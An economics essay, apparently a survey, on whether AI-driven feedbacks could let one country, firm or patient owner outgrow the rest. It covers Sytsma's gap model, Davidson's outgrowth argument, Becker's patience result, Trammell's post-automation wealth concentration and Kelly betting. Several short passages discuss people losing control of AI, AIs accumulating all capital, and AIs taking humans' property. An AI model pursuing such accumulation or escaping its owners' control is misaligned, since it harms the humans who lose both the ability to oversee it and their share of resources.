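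Sytsma also concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That conclusion needs qualifying, because the equations contain no threshold beyond which a lead becomes irreversible. Whether a gap grows depends on the strength of the feedbacks, not on its current size. A late policy fails in the model either because it is too weak to reverse the feedback or because the lead reaches 100-fold before the policy has had time to work. A lead would become irreversible only if something else happened, such as the follower becoming too poor to keep the policy going.

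### Why the shares are not probabilities

Half of the runs ended in extreme dominance, but this doesn't mean that extreme dominance has a 50% chance, because the range chosen for one parameter makes the lead widen in most runs. Sytsma drew that parameter, the self-feedback of technology, uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of draws are positive. Every positive draw makes the lead widen, whatever the other parameters are.

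One can roughly correct for this. About 2,500 runs would have had positive self-feedback, and 1,942 of them (78%) reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did (between 5 and 6%). Someone who gave self-reinforcing technology a 10% chance and accepted all the other ranges would get a 100-fold gap about 13% of the time instead of 51%.

The upper limit of 0.50 is a guess. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves by about 1.4 log units a year, and supposes that automating research makes this four times as fast, an increase of about 4.2 a year. Half of the improvement counts towards the technology gap, and the leader keeps a quarter of the increase, which gives about 0.53. The quarter is an assumption about diffusion, which is the point in dispute.

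The calculation also seems to confuse a steady growth advantage with self-feedback. If the leader's software improves at a steady, faster rate, the logarithmic gap widens by the same amount every year. A self-feedback of 0.50 is a much stronger claim, because it means the gap widens by more each year as it grows.

Sytsma used ranges from 0 to 1 for β and ρ and says that no historical evidence bears on them. The equations are linear, so a follower doesn't copy any harder when it is far behind. If it did, Sytsma notes, some leads that grow without limit in the model would level off at a very large gap. The model also assumes that AI can perfectly substitute for people. This strengthens the results where AI is still little used, because a shortage of human work would otherwise limit what extra AI could add. Apart from two policies that Sytsma imposes, the model includes no response to the growing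 gap from governments, alliances or tax authorities.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) describes a similar possibility with a different cause. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same shares of world output. After full automation, however, a country could use its output to build AI and robots, which would add to its labour and produce more output. Davidson argues that growth would then keep speeding up, though he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed growth up much.

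If growth speeds up, a fixed lead in time becomes an ever larger lead in size. In Davidson's example, one economy is 50% bigger than another and both grow at 3% a year, so the leader is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, the leader will still be 14 years ahead. Output will double seven times in those 14 years, so the leader's economy will be 128 times as large as the other.

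One objection Davidson considers is that countries trade, so the relevant unit is the trading bloc. If the United States cut itself off with 25% of world output, it would lose to the other 75%, and a leader needs more than half to win. Davidson thinks the US could pass half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise in US output relative to the rest of the world's would move the ratio between them from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the US about 73% of the total.

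No country makes everything it needs. Chipmakers everywhere, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. But if ending trade cut everyone's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and at very high growth rates it would soon make up the loss. A winning coalition might also fear that a majority of its members would later cut off the rest in the same way. Davidson expects that a shared ideology, binding agreements or a single national government could prevent this.

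Davidson finds diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to others, the hardest objection to answer. Rivals can copy discoveries that the leader had to make itself. The chart OpenAI published when it announced its o1 model, showing how performance improved with more computing per answer, was enough to make similar systems easier to build. When a developer sells access to a model, rivals can train their own models on its answers. Most factories and workers are also outside the leading country, so American AI companies competing for business would, for example, help German factories make new kinds of robots. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

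Under Sytsma's equations, such an effort could turn a shrinking gap into a growing one. In the example with feedbacks of 0.1, cutting both decay rates from 0.2 to 0.05 would make the gap double every 14 years instead of halving every 7.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argued in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that technology would stop spreading to other countries without much effort by the leader. He thought people couldn't understand many of the products that a superintelligent AI designed, and would copy the rest too late. Davidson replied that the followers would have powerful AI too, because they could buy it or catch up. The two disagree mostly about whether the leader would let the followers do this. Kokotajlo expects it to sabotage or outmanoeuvre its rivals within months.

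Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised a different problem in the same discussion. The United States has an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's but still can't dictate to it, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. Davidson answered that a large enough technological lead might eventually remove that protection.

A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Most of the sun's energy is one such resource, since less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the energy available in space, and it would keep that share after other countries had caught up in technology.

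Davidson thinks it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to build more physical capital than the rest of the world owns, about $400 trillion, before the monopoly ended. Starting from $1 trillion, this takes nine doublings. If the company had nine months, its robots and factories would have to double every month, but Davidson expected a doubling to take about a year just after AI becomes able to do all human work. After readers pointed out that the company's AI would keep improving in the meantime, Davidson raised the estimate of the company's chances but would still bet against it.

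### Is AI research reinforcing itself?

Evidence that AI capabilities spread between countries is easy to find. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek, working under American export controls, released a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that China produced more than 35% of research publications in top-tier journals in 2022 and received nearly 70% of the world's AI patents in 2024–2025, though many of those patents may be worth little. Sytsma argues that catching up in models doesn't close the gaps in deployment or hardware. That is correct, but in the simulations those gaps rarely led to extreme dominance by themselves.

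So a great deal depends on whether better AI speeds up AI research enough, and even fully automating the research might not be sufficient. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models a laboratory where AI does all the research. Better software is like having more researchers, but further improvements get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of software quality makes the research effort 1.7 times as productive and the next improvement 1.4 times as hard. Progress then speeds up by about a fifth with each doubling. If the two numbers are swapped, progress slows down.

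Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI raises the productivity of AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They calculate that this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of general AI ability, to raise that productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate, from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, that each point has added about 9% since coding agents arrived, and they see signs that this figure is rising.

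This threshold also matters for whether Sytsma's self-feedback is positive or negative. If two developers have the same staff and chips and learn nothing from each other, the one with better software improves faster above the threshold, so its lead grows. Below the threshold, the one behind improves faster because it still has the easier discoveries to make, and any copying narrows the gap further. At 9%, AI would belong with the runs of which only 5 or 6% ended in a 100-fold gap.

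That may not last. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI models with human experts at choosing which AI experiments to run, and measures how much computing power good choices save. This saving used to double with every 15.7 points on the index, but since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 it has doubled with every 4.6. The newer rate is about 15% a point, almost exactly at the threshold. But the uncertainty range is about 8% to 22%, and the gain applies only to the part of research spending that pays for experiments AI directs. *TasteVal* calls these calculations naive extrapolations.

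Reports from inside Google conflict on how much AI is speeding up its own development. AI's share of the company's new code has risen from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Yet Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The speed-up may be too recent to have shown up in October, but Kavukcuoglu's remark, made in an interview, is weaker evidence than a measured trend would be.

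An acceleration could also be short. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that code already using 50% of a chip's capacity can only get twice as fast. Progress might be rapid in tasks that computers can check easily, such as speeding up code, and then stall on the rest. It might also stay within AI research and do little for the wider economy, so the technology gap would widen without much effect on income.

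A speed-up widens the leader's advantage only if rivals don't get it too. The Decoder reports that some employees at Google DeepMind may use Claude Code, the coding tool of its competitor Anthropic. A developer could keep its best research tools to itself, but that would weaken another feedback, because it would lose sales that help pay for its chips.

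## Whether the most patient owners end up with everything

RAND's model of a widening lead leaves out patience, which could matter more to an owner's wealth than a head start. Once owners have moved their money out of a firm that is falling behind, they increase their share of total wealth by spending less of their income than other owners do. If this continued long enough, the most patient owners would end up with everything.

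### The most patient household

In a 1928 article on saving, the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that if people discount the future at different rates, society will divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level" (quoted in Mitra and Sorger 2013, *On Ramsey's conjecture*). Someone with a discount rate of 5% a year values 105 next year about as much as 100 today, while a more patient person might have a rate of 2%.

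Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this. The model has a fixed number of households that live forever, or families that behave as if they did. Each household earns a wage, may own capital but can't borrow, and has a fixed discount rate. One household is more patient than all the others. Everyone correctly foresees all future wages and returns, and no household is big enough to influence them. Each extra machine adds less to output than the last, because the number of workers is fixed.

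This economy has only one steady state with any capital in it. The most patient household owns all of the capital, and the others spend exactly what they earn in wages. The total amount of capital, K\*, satisfies

f′(K\*) − δ = ρ₁

Here f′(K\*) is what one more unit of capital would add to yearly output, δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year, and ρ₁ is the discount rate of the most patient household. The left side is the return on capital after wear and tear, so capital builds up until this return falls to the lowest discount rate in the economy.

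To see why the others lose their capital, suppose two households have discount rates of 2% and 5%. If the return starts at 8%, both have a reason to save, and their saving pushes the return down. Once it falls below 5%, the return is too low for the impatient household to keep saving, and it starts to spend its capital. The patient household keeps saving until the return reaches 2%. The impatient household won't hold on to capital at that return, so it ends up living on its wages.

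Starting wealth does not affect this outcome. The patient household could begin with nothing and save out of its wages. A tiny gap in patience, such as 2.0% against 2.1%, would also be enough, although the process would take longer.

Becker's proof describes the steady state but doesn't show that the economy reaches it. The economy might not reach it if households make decisions at intervals, such as once a year. Mitra and Sorger review examples in which impatient households never lose their capital for good, and one in which even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. They prove that if households adjust continuously, as Ramsey assumed, the most patient one owns all the capital after a finite time.

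The ban on borrowing protects the impatient. In a similar model from 1982 that allowed loans, Truman Bewley found that every household except the most patient eventually consumed nothing. Presumably the other households had promised all their future wages to their creditors.

### Why history looks different

No country has come close to this result. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2014) tried to explain why, using a simpler model. Each year's resources produce the next year's, and the same owners control both. Some owners invest nearly everything, while others spend part of what they have. The spenders' share falls until very patient owners hold almost all of the world's resources. The distribution then stops changing, because the remaining owners' resources all grow at the same rate. Someone with 1% of the world's resources could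 expect to keep that share for as long as everybody stayed patient.

Unlike Becker's model, Christiano's allows many winners, whose shares depend on what they started with. It also tracks which values control resources, instead of which people do. A set of values controls a resource if the resource is used to serve those values. If a miser leaves a fortune to a child who gambles, control passes to different values even though the money stays in the family.

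Christiano calls the model naive and says it clearly doesn't fit the past. If it did, long-term investors would already dominate the world economy and save almost all of their income. His main explanation is that the most important resource has been people, whom earlier generations can't control. A landowner in 1700 could leave land to an heir, but couldn't control what the heir cared about or what the tenants' grandchildren invented.

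Cheap machine intelligence could remove this obstacle. Christiano expected it to push wages below what a person needs to live on, leaving people economically important only as decision-makers. The valuable resources would then be machines, land, raw materials and ideas, all of which people can own. He considered it plausible, though far from certain, that influence would "crystallize" soon after machines reached human level.

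The argument holds only if machines do what their owners want. If owners can't control the next generation of machines, they are back in the landowner's position. Christiano recognised this and suggested that much of the world's influence might shift to machines with values unlike ours.

### How long patience takes to win

Suppose machines do all the work, so nobody earns wages, and the return on capital stays constant as capital accumulates. One owner starts with 1% of all wealth and saves 99% of income, while everyone else saves 90%. The table shows how long it takes the thrifty owner to hold more wealth than all the others combined.

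| Return on capital | Thrifty owner's growth | Others' growth | Years to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.95% | 4.5% | 1,020 |
| 30% | 29.7% | 27% | 170 |
| 100% | 99% | 90% | 51 |

Nobody in this example gets poorer. At a return of 30%, even the less patient owners' wealth doubles every two to three years. In Becker's economy, the return drops until impatient households prefer to use up their capital. Starting wealth also matters much more in this example than in Becker's economy, because a patient person with no capital has no wages to save.

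How quickly patient owners pull ahead depends on whether owners spend a larger fraction of their wealth when returns rise. An owner who saves 90% of income spends 0.5% of their wealth each year at a 5% return, and 3% at a 30% return. If owners instead kept spending the same fraction of their wealth, the gap in growth would stay at 0.45 points, and the thrifty owner would still need 1,020 years. The standard theory of saving supports the 1,020-year figure when people differ only in their discount rates, because a higher return then adds equally to everyone's growth. Faster economic growth therefore helps patient owners win sooner only if impatient owners spend a larger fraction of their wealth when returns are high.

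### If capital no longer needs labour

Trammell's essay with Dwarkesh Patel applies similar reasoning to families and foundations after full automation. It assumes that capital becomes a gross substitute for labour, that the rich save more and earn higher returns, that new entrepreneurs stop disrupting old fortunes, and that owners can bind their heirs. Under these assumptions, and without heavy taxes on wealth, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition or to their heirs. Within that group, it would go to those who saved the most and took the right amount of risk.

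The assumption about labour, if true, would be a break with the past. Besides the estimates of how easily machines replace workers, Trammell points out that capital's share of income stayed roughly constant for a long time. This would be a coincidence if capital or labour could produce output without the other, but it makes sense if production needs both in fixed proportions.

Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour. Suppose an economy had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could each do the same work as a worker. Making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better, so most inventions should improve the robots. Inventors' focus on labour therefore suggests that labour limited production. The fairly even growth of rich countries suggests the same, because better technology would have permanently raised their growth rate if machines could already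 multiply without workers.

Piketty's evidence for the opposite view came from Britain and France. In the middle of the twentieth century, both had less capital relative to output than before or since. If labour and capital were complements, capital's share of income should have risen, but it fell. Trammell cites a 2014 reanalysis by the economist Matthew Rognlie, which left out housing and corrected for depreciation and changes in prices. In the corrected figures, the amount of capital relative to output and capital's share of income moved in opposite directions, as they would if labour and capital were complements. However, all of this evidence comes from economies in which machines needed people to run them.

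The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share to 60 or 70%, but doubts that it would approach 100%. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), he argues that a share near 100% requires either machines that can replace people perfectly in every task or capital that grows without limit relative to labour. For capital to keep growing, the return on the next machine must always cover depreciation and still pay savers enough to wait. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, each machine has to earn 33% of its price every year, however many machines there already are. A lasting shortage of land, for example, could push earnings below that level and stop the growth.

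Most of the 30% comes from obsolescence, which makes the hurdle less severe than it sounds, because the progress that makes old machines lose value also lets each dollar buy more output. Suppose a machine costs $100 and earns $33 a year, and next year an equally good machine costs $70. If the new machine also earns $33 a year, it earns 47% of its price. Growth stops only if extra machines drive down earnings per machine about as fast as the price of machines falls.

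Albrecht's argument is stronger for the transition, when some work still needs people. Wages would then spread income more widely than in Trammell's end state, though they might not spread ownership of capital. In Becker's model, a single household ends up with all the capital even though people earn wages forever and the return on capital falls.

Land has a similar effect. Trammell puts natural resources' share of world income at about 5%, and expects it to approach 100% only once solar panels and robot factories fill the world. If land became the bottleneck, its owners would get a windfall, and the return on machines would fall. Patient owners could still buy the land from impatient ones. The median American house currently costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so who gets the windfall could depend on who thought to buy such land beforehand.

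### Whether the rich stay ahead

Capital is already distributed much more unequally than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell puts it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the public shares held by households, and the poorest half own 1%.

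If all income came from capital, income inequality would rise to match inequality in wealth. It would then stay there if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. It would keep rising only if some owners' wealth persistently grew faster than others'.

Rich people have tended to save more than poor people, but Trammell's conclusion would hold even if this stopped. If some people always save more, for whatever reason, they will eventually be among the richest, and from then on the rich will save more than the poor.

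Differences in returns can matter as much as differences in saving. If an owner earns 5.5% and saves 90% of it, their wealth grows at 4.95% a year, the same rate as for an owner who earns 5% and saves 99%. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones from 1980 to 2010, and attributed this to their ability to hire better managers and their access to more kinds of investment. Ordinary savers also can't easily invest in private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to Trammell. At the time of Trammell's essay, for example, the sultan of Oman could invest in xAI but an American with a standard pension account could not.

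That example is already out of date. SpaceX, which had bought xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November with an $81.3 billion offering, the largest in history, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Still, the public could buy shares only after the companies' earliest and fastest growth. Trammell also expects fewer companies to list their shares if wealth becomes very concentrated, because ordinary people's savings would be too small to make listing worthwhile.

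AI could also narrow the gap in returns between the rich and everyone else by giving everyone good investment advice and making private companies easier to value. The premise that the rich will earn higher returns is therefore less certain than the claim that some people will save more. But even a small advantage in returns would be enough to concentrate wealth if it lasted.

### What happens to newcomers

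Old fortunes become a smaller share of total wealth when new people get rich. Much of economic growth comes from small companies that grow very fast, often by taking customers from established ones. Founders and early employees own part of these companies, so some of the gains go to people who weren't already wealthy. Trammell expects this source of new fortunes to disappear after full automation, because investors no longer have to give a human founder a large stake if an AI system can start and run a company.

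Today young people earn wages, save some of them and own capital by the time they are old. Poor countries can catch up by importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive. If labour adds little to output, a child's wealth depends on how much the parents have and how much of it they pass on, and a country's income depends largely on the capital it started with.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that people will run out of valuable work. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he notes that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81% in 1810 to about 1% two centuries later, and that the new jobs paid far better. He expects people to keep wanting things made by other people, including art and podcasts. As evidence, he says Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-generated videos, had dropped to 59th in Apple's App Store, below more than ten social apps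 built around people.

One app's ranking is weak evidence about the next century. But if Thompson is right about what people want, newcomers could still get rich. A few paid musicians wouldn't change the distribution of wealth very much, so the taste for human work would have to be strong enough to prevent full automation in Trammell's sense.

### Binding the heirs

A family has to stay patient for a very long time to benefit from patience. Suppose each 30-year generation has a one-in-ten chance of producing an heir who spends everything. A fortune then has about a 55% chance of lasting the 170 years that the thrifty owner needed at a 30% return, but only a 3% chance of lasting 1,020 years. After full automation, such an heir's descendants would have no wages to start again with.

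Splitting a fortune between two heirs every 30 years also slows the growth of each family branch's wealth by about 2.3 points a year, unless the heirs marry into money. This would nearly cancel the 2.7 points that the thrifty owner gains over the others at a 30% return.

A trust can avoid both problems by keeping the fortune together and limiting what heirs may spend. Trammell notes that it may be easier to commit AI systems to a fixed policy than people. An AI trustee could in principle follow its instructions for centuries. But a trust lasts only as long as the law allows. Landed families once used a legal arrangement called the fee tail to stop heirs from selling the family estate, but most Western countries abolished it one to two hundred years ago.

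Foundations have no heirs to restrain, but American law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell considers this minimum close to meaningless if returns are many times higher. It would then do little to slow a foundation's growth, but it could still reduce the foundation's share of total wealth. At a return of 30%, owners who save 90% of their income spend only 3% of their wealth, so a foundation that spends 5% grows more slowly than they do, by 2 percentage points a year. At a return of 100%, those owners spend 10% of their wealth, and the foundation grows faster than they do.

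In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the discussion of heirs because he expects AI advanced enough for this scenario to have cured ageing. The original owners would then keep their fortunes, which would remove the risk of a spendthrift child. An owner might still change their mind about saving over a thousand years.

### Whether property would be safe

These arguments also assume that owners can keep what they own. Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI so capable still under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of it, or that if they didn't, abundance would change how societies understand property.

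Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell's conclusion follows from the essay's premises if several unstated ones are added. Humans must remain the main owners of capital. They must be able to make sensible investment decisions while surrounded by much more capable AIs. And everyone must respect property claims of any size indefinitely, even a claim to a galaxy.

Even patient owners can lose their wealth in a revolution. French nobles lost estates in the one that began in 1789, and Russian landowners and shareholders lost almost everything after 1917. Trammell makes the forecast conditional on such shocks ending, and AI might help to end them.

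A shock that takes the same fraction from every owner leaves their shares unchanged. Shocks could keep the most patient owners from ending up with everything if they hit those owners harder, which seems quite likely once their fortunes are the largest and most visible. At a return of 30%, the thrifty owner's fortune grows 2.7 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. If that owner alone also faced a 2.7% chance each year of losing everything, they would have about a 1% chance of still having the fortune after 170 years.

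Owners could also lose out without anyone taking their property. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, argued in response to Trammell's essay that a rapid transition would create new kinds of capital, and that AIs would know much better than people which of these were valuable. People might keep all their shares while the companies they had invested in became irrelevant. Kulveit expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. If ownership arrangements become too complicated for small investors to follow, they may also struggle to prove what they own or to notice that someone has diluted their stake.

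AIs might become owners. Mowshowitz argues that if the law lets AIs own property, the ones directed to accumulate it will end up with all the capital. An AI that spent nothing on itself would save its whole income, so the most patient household in Becker's economy might be an AI. If the law doesn't let AIs own property, Mowshowitz thinks they would find it hard to trade. That seems less of a problem than Mowshowitz suggests, since employees buy and sell for their companies without owning the goods. But the human owners would then have to check what their AIs were doing.

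Some people have proposed giving AIs property so that they have a stake in the legal system. An AI with investments might prefer courts that protect everybody's property. Mowshowitz replies that AIs could respect one another's property and still take everyone else's, as has often happened to groups with wealth but no power. This is probably the most serious objection to the idea that early owners will keep their share, because property rights depend on somebody being willing and able to enforce them, and saving more doesn't ensure that anybody will be.

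### Owning and controlling

Even an owner whose property is safe may have little say in how it is used. Under Anthropic's 2026 share structure, for example, the public can buy Class A shares, which have a claim on the company's profits and one vote each. Together, these shares can never have more than 49.9% of the vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A single Class F share, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own, has no claim on profits but has the other 50.1% of the vote on almost every question that shareholders decide.

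Another single share, also with no claim on profits, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. Amazon and Google, among others, hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as Class A shares but generally no votes.

The founders' control doesn't depend on their wealth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of the company in August, according to *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026). By October, each founder had about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, based on Lichtenberg's report that another block of 846.8 million shares was about 5%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake. Together they would then own about 2% of Anthropic and still have a majority of the shareholder votes on most matters.

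A patient investor could buy every share available to the public and never gain control. The share equation describes that investor's claim on the profits but not their voting power. Saving doesn't increase the founders' voting power, and new shares can't dilute it.

Control still affects how fast other people's fortunes grow, because those who run a company decide how much it pays out and how much risk it takes. Investors who dislike a company's terms can refuse to fund it, but Anthropic raised a record sum anyway. It is also becoming more common for companies to go public with more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 did so, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

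Unlike a fortune, the founders' control has a limit. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the holding company, so unless the rules change or people live much longer, it will probably be gone within this century. The trust's share has no expiry date. If both the trust and the company last, trustees in 2126 could choose most of the board without owning any of the company, and the dividends could go to the descendants of its most patient investors.

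## Risk, luck and accurate beliefs in the growth of fortunes

Two owners who save the same fraction of their income can have fortunes that grow at very different rates, because one takes more risk or judges the odds better. Taking more risk often raises an investor's expected wealth, but beyond a certain point it also makes ruin almost certain.

### The Kelly rule

Suppose an investor can bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A winning bet pays back double the stake, and a losing bet pays nothing. Each dollar staked on heads returns $1.20 on average, so an investor who wants the highest expected wealth should stake everything every time. After ten bets, an investor who does this has a 0.6% chance of owning 1,024 times their starting wealth and a 99.4% chance of owning nothing. The average of these outcomes is about 6.2 times the starting wealth. With more bets, the average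 keeps rising while the chance of having any money left falls towards zero.

An investor who always stakes a fixed part of their wealth keeps something after every loss, but can still stake too much. In a typical run of five bets, they win three and lose two. If they stake 20% each time, their wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 1.11. If they stake 40%, the factor is 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.99, so they slowly lose money on a bet that is in their favour. For a stake *f*, the logarithm of wealth grows on average by

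g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

per bet. The table shows wealth after 100 bets as a multiple of starting wealth.

| Stake | Log growth per bet | Average wealth | Wealth with exactly 60 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 51 | 7.5 |
| 40% | −0.2% | 2,200 | 0.78 |
| 100% | −∞ | 83 million | 0 |

The very high averages come from rare runs with far more than 60 wins. Over a long series the fraction of wins almost certainly approaches 60%, so log growth is a better guide than the average to how any particular investor will do.

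The *Kelly rule*, which John Kelly proposed in 1956, is to choose the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For an even-money bet, the stake as a share of wealth is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, so a 60% chance of winning gives a stake of 60% − 40% = 20%. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), Breiman proved that, in the long run, a Kelly investor's wealth grows without limit relative to that of anyone whose strategy stays substantially different. He also proved that the Kelly investor takes the least time, on average, to reach a very distant wealth target. When several bets are available, a Kelly investor usually spreads money over many of them instead of putting it all on the one with the highest expected return.

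### Whether investors should want the fastest growth

In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted in 2011), the economist Paul Samuelson agreed that someone who follows the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up richer than someone who follows "my own tastes for risk", but he saw no reason to change his tastes.

For example, suppose an investor's satisfaction with wealth *w* is −1/w, so that losing half of it hurts twice as much as doubling it helps. This investor does best by staking about 10% of their wealth on each coin toss. Their wealth grows by 1.5% a bet instead of the Kelly investor's 2.0%, in exchange for fewer bad runs. After 100 typical bets, the Kelly investor has about 1.7 times as much, and after 1,000 about 160 times as much. The cautious investor gets richer and hasn't made a mistake, but their share of total wealth shrinks towards zero.

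Some people might reasonably want to take more risk than they would under the Kelly rule. A philanthropist who can always save another life for $5,000 may care about little besides expected wealth. If such people stake everything whenever the odds are good, nearly all of them will eventually be ruined. So selection favours the Kelly rule whether or not anyone wants to maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth.

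Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, find that most investors who maximise expected satisfaction over a very long period base their choices on outcomes that almost never happen. The exception is investors with logarithmic satisfaction. Investors who tolerate a lot of risk choose as if good years will be unusually common, and cautious ones as if bad years will be. For a standard family of tastes, each investor chooses the same portfolio as a Kelly investor who is wrong about the odds. The cautious investor who stakes 10% on the coin bets exactly like a Kelly investor who thinks it lands heads 55% of the time, so too much caution slows growth in the same way as pessimism.

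Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, names Warren Buffett and John Maynard Keynes among those who invested roughly as if they were using the Kelly rule, with very large positions in a few assets. But the list leaves out people who made equally concentrated bets and failed.

### How markets select beliefs

The Kelly rule works only for someone who knows the odds. An investor who thought the 60% coin landed heads 70% of the time would stake 40% and slowly lose money. In a market, the odds also depend on what other investors believe, because their money moves prices. According to the *market selection hypothesis*, investors with false beliefs lose their money to better-informed ones, until prices reflect the truth.

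Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, illustrate this with a simple market. One claim pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $1 if it lands tails. Two investors start with equal wealth and save the same fraction of it, but one correctly believes that the chance of heads is 50% and the other believes it is 60%. Both have logarithmic utility, so each divides their savings between the claims in proportion to the probabilities they assign. The price of the heads claim is then the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, or 55 cents.

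Heads multiplies the mistaken investor's wealth relative to the other's by 60/50, or 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 40/50, or 0.8. One head and one tail together multiply it by 0.96, so the mistaken investor falls behind by about 2% a toss and has half as much relative to the accurate one after about 34 tosses. The price of heads gradually moves to 50 cents, although neither investor has learned anything. Blume and Easley point out that after each toss, the two shares of wealth change exactly as a statistician would change the probabilities of two competing theories.

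They generalise this to a survival index for each investor:

s = ln β − Σ p ln(p/b)

The discount factor, β, is how much the investor values consumption in the next period relative to consumption now. For each event, *p* is the true probability and *b* is the probability the investor assigns to it. The sum is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to the belief, which is zero if the belief is correct and positive otherwise. For the mistaken investor it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. An investor whose index is lower than another's eventually loses almost everything.

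Greater patience can make up for false beliefs. If the accurate investor has a discount factor of 0.95, their index is −0.0513. The mistaken investor, with a discount factor of 0.97, has a slightly higher index of −0.0305 − 0.0204 = −0.0509, so their share of the wealth very slowly approaches 100%. The price of heads then settles at 60 cents even though the coin is fair.

Risk tolerance doesn't appear in this index, but it did matter in a model that Blume and Easley published in 1992. Everyone in that model saved the same fraction of their wealth, and a Kelly investor with correct beliefs would win. But if nobody followed the Kelly rule, an investor with inaccurate beliefs could beat one with accurate beliefs. Suppose two people have the cautious −1/w tastes and bet on the 60% coin. The one who knows the odds stakes 10%, and the one who thinks the chance of heads is 69% stakes 20%. The second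 person's mistake cancels out their caution, so their wealth grows faster.

*Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) finds that when investors choose how much to save and are equally patient, those with accurate beliefs eventually hold almost all the wealth. *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extends this result to any economy with complete markets and bounded total output. Markets are complete if people can buy or sell a claim on every possible event. Someone convinced that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time will then sell most of their claims on futures where about half the tosses are heads, because they consider those futures very unlikely, although over many tosses one of them will almost certainly happen. Caution makes the mistaken investor lose wealth more slowly, but the accurate investor still ends up with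 almost all of it.

Investors may also learn. According to Blume and Easley, markets favour investors who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and whose initial set of possibilities includes the truth. Among these investors, those with fewer possibilities to rule out learn faster and do better.

### When accurate investors lose

Real markets are far from complete. For example, nobody can insure a career against every event or buy shares in every promising private company. In Blume and Easley (2007), *Market Competition and Selection*, irrational optimists bid up the price of an asset so far that rational investors prefer to spend more now and save less. This is the right decision for the rational investors, but the optimists end up with all the wealth as a result.

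Accurate investors can also lose in complete markets if they have recursive preferences. Standard models use one number for both how much people dislike risk and how reluctant they are to shift spending between years, while recursive preferences use a separate number for each. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, found that with these preferences, people whose beliefs are less accurate can survive, or even take over, under a wide range of plausible assumptions.

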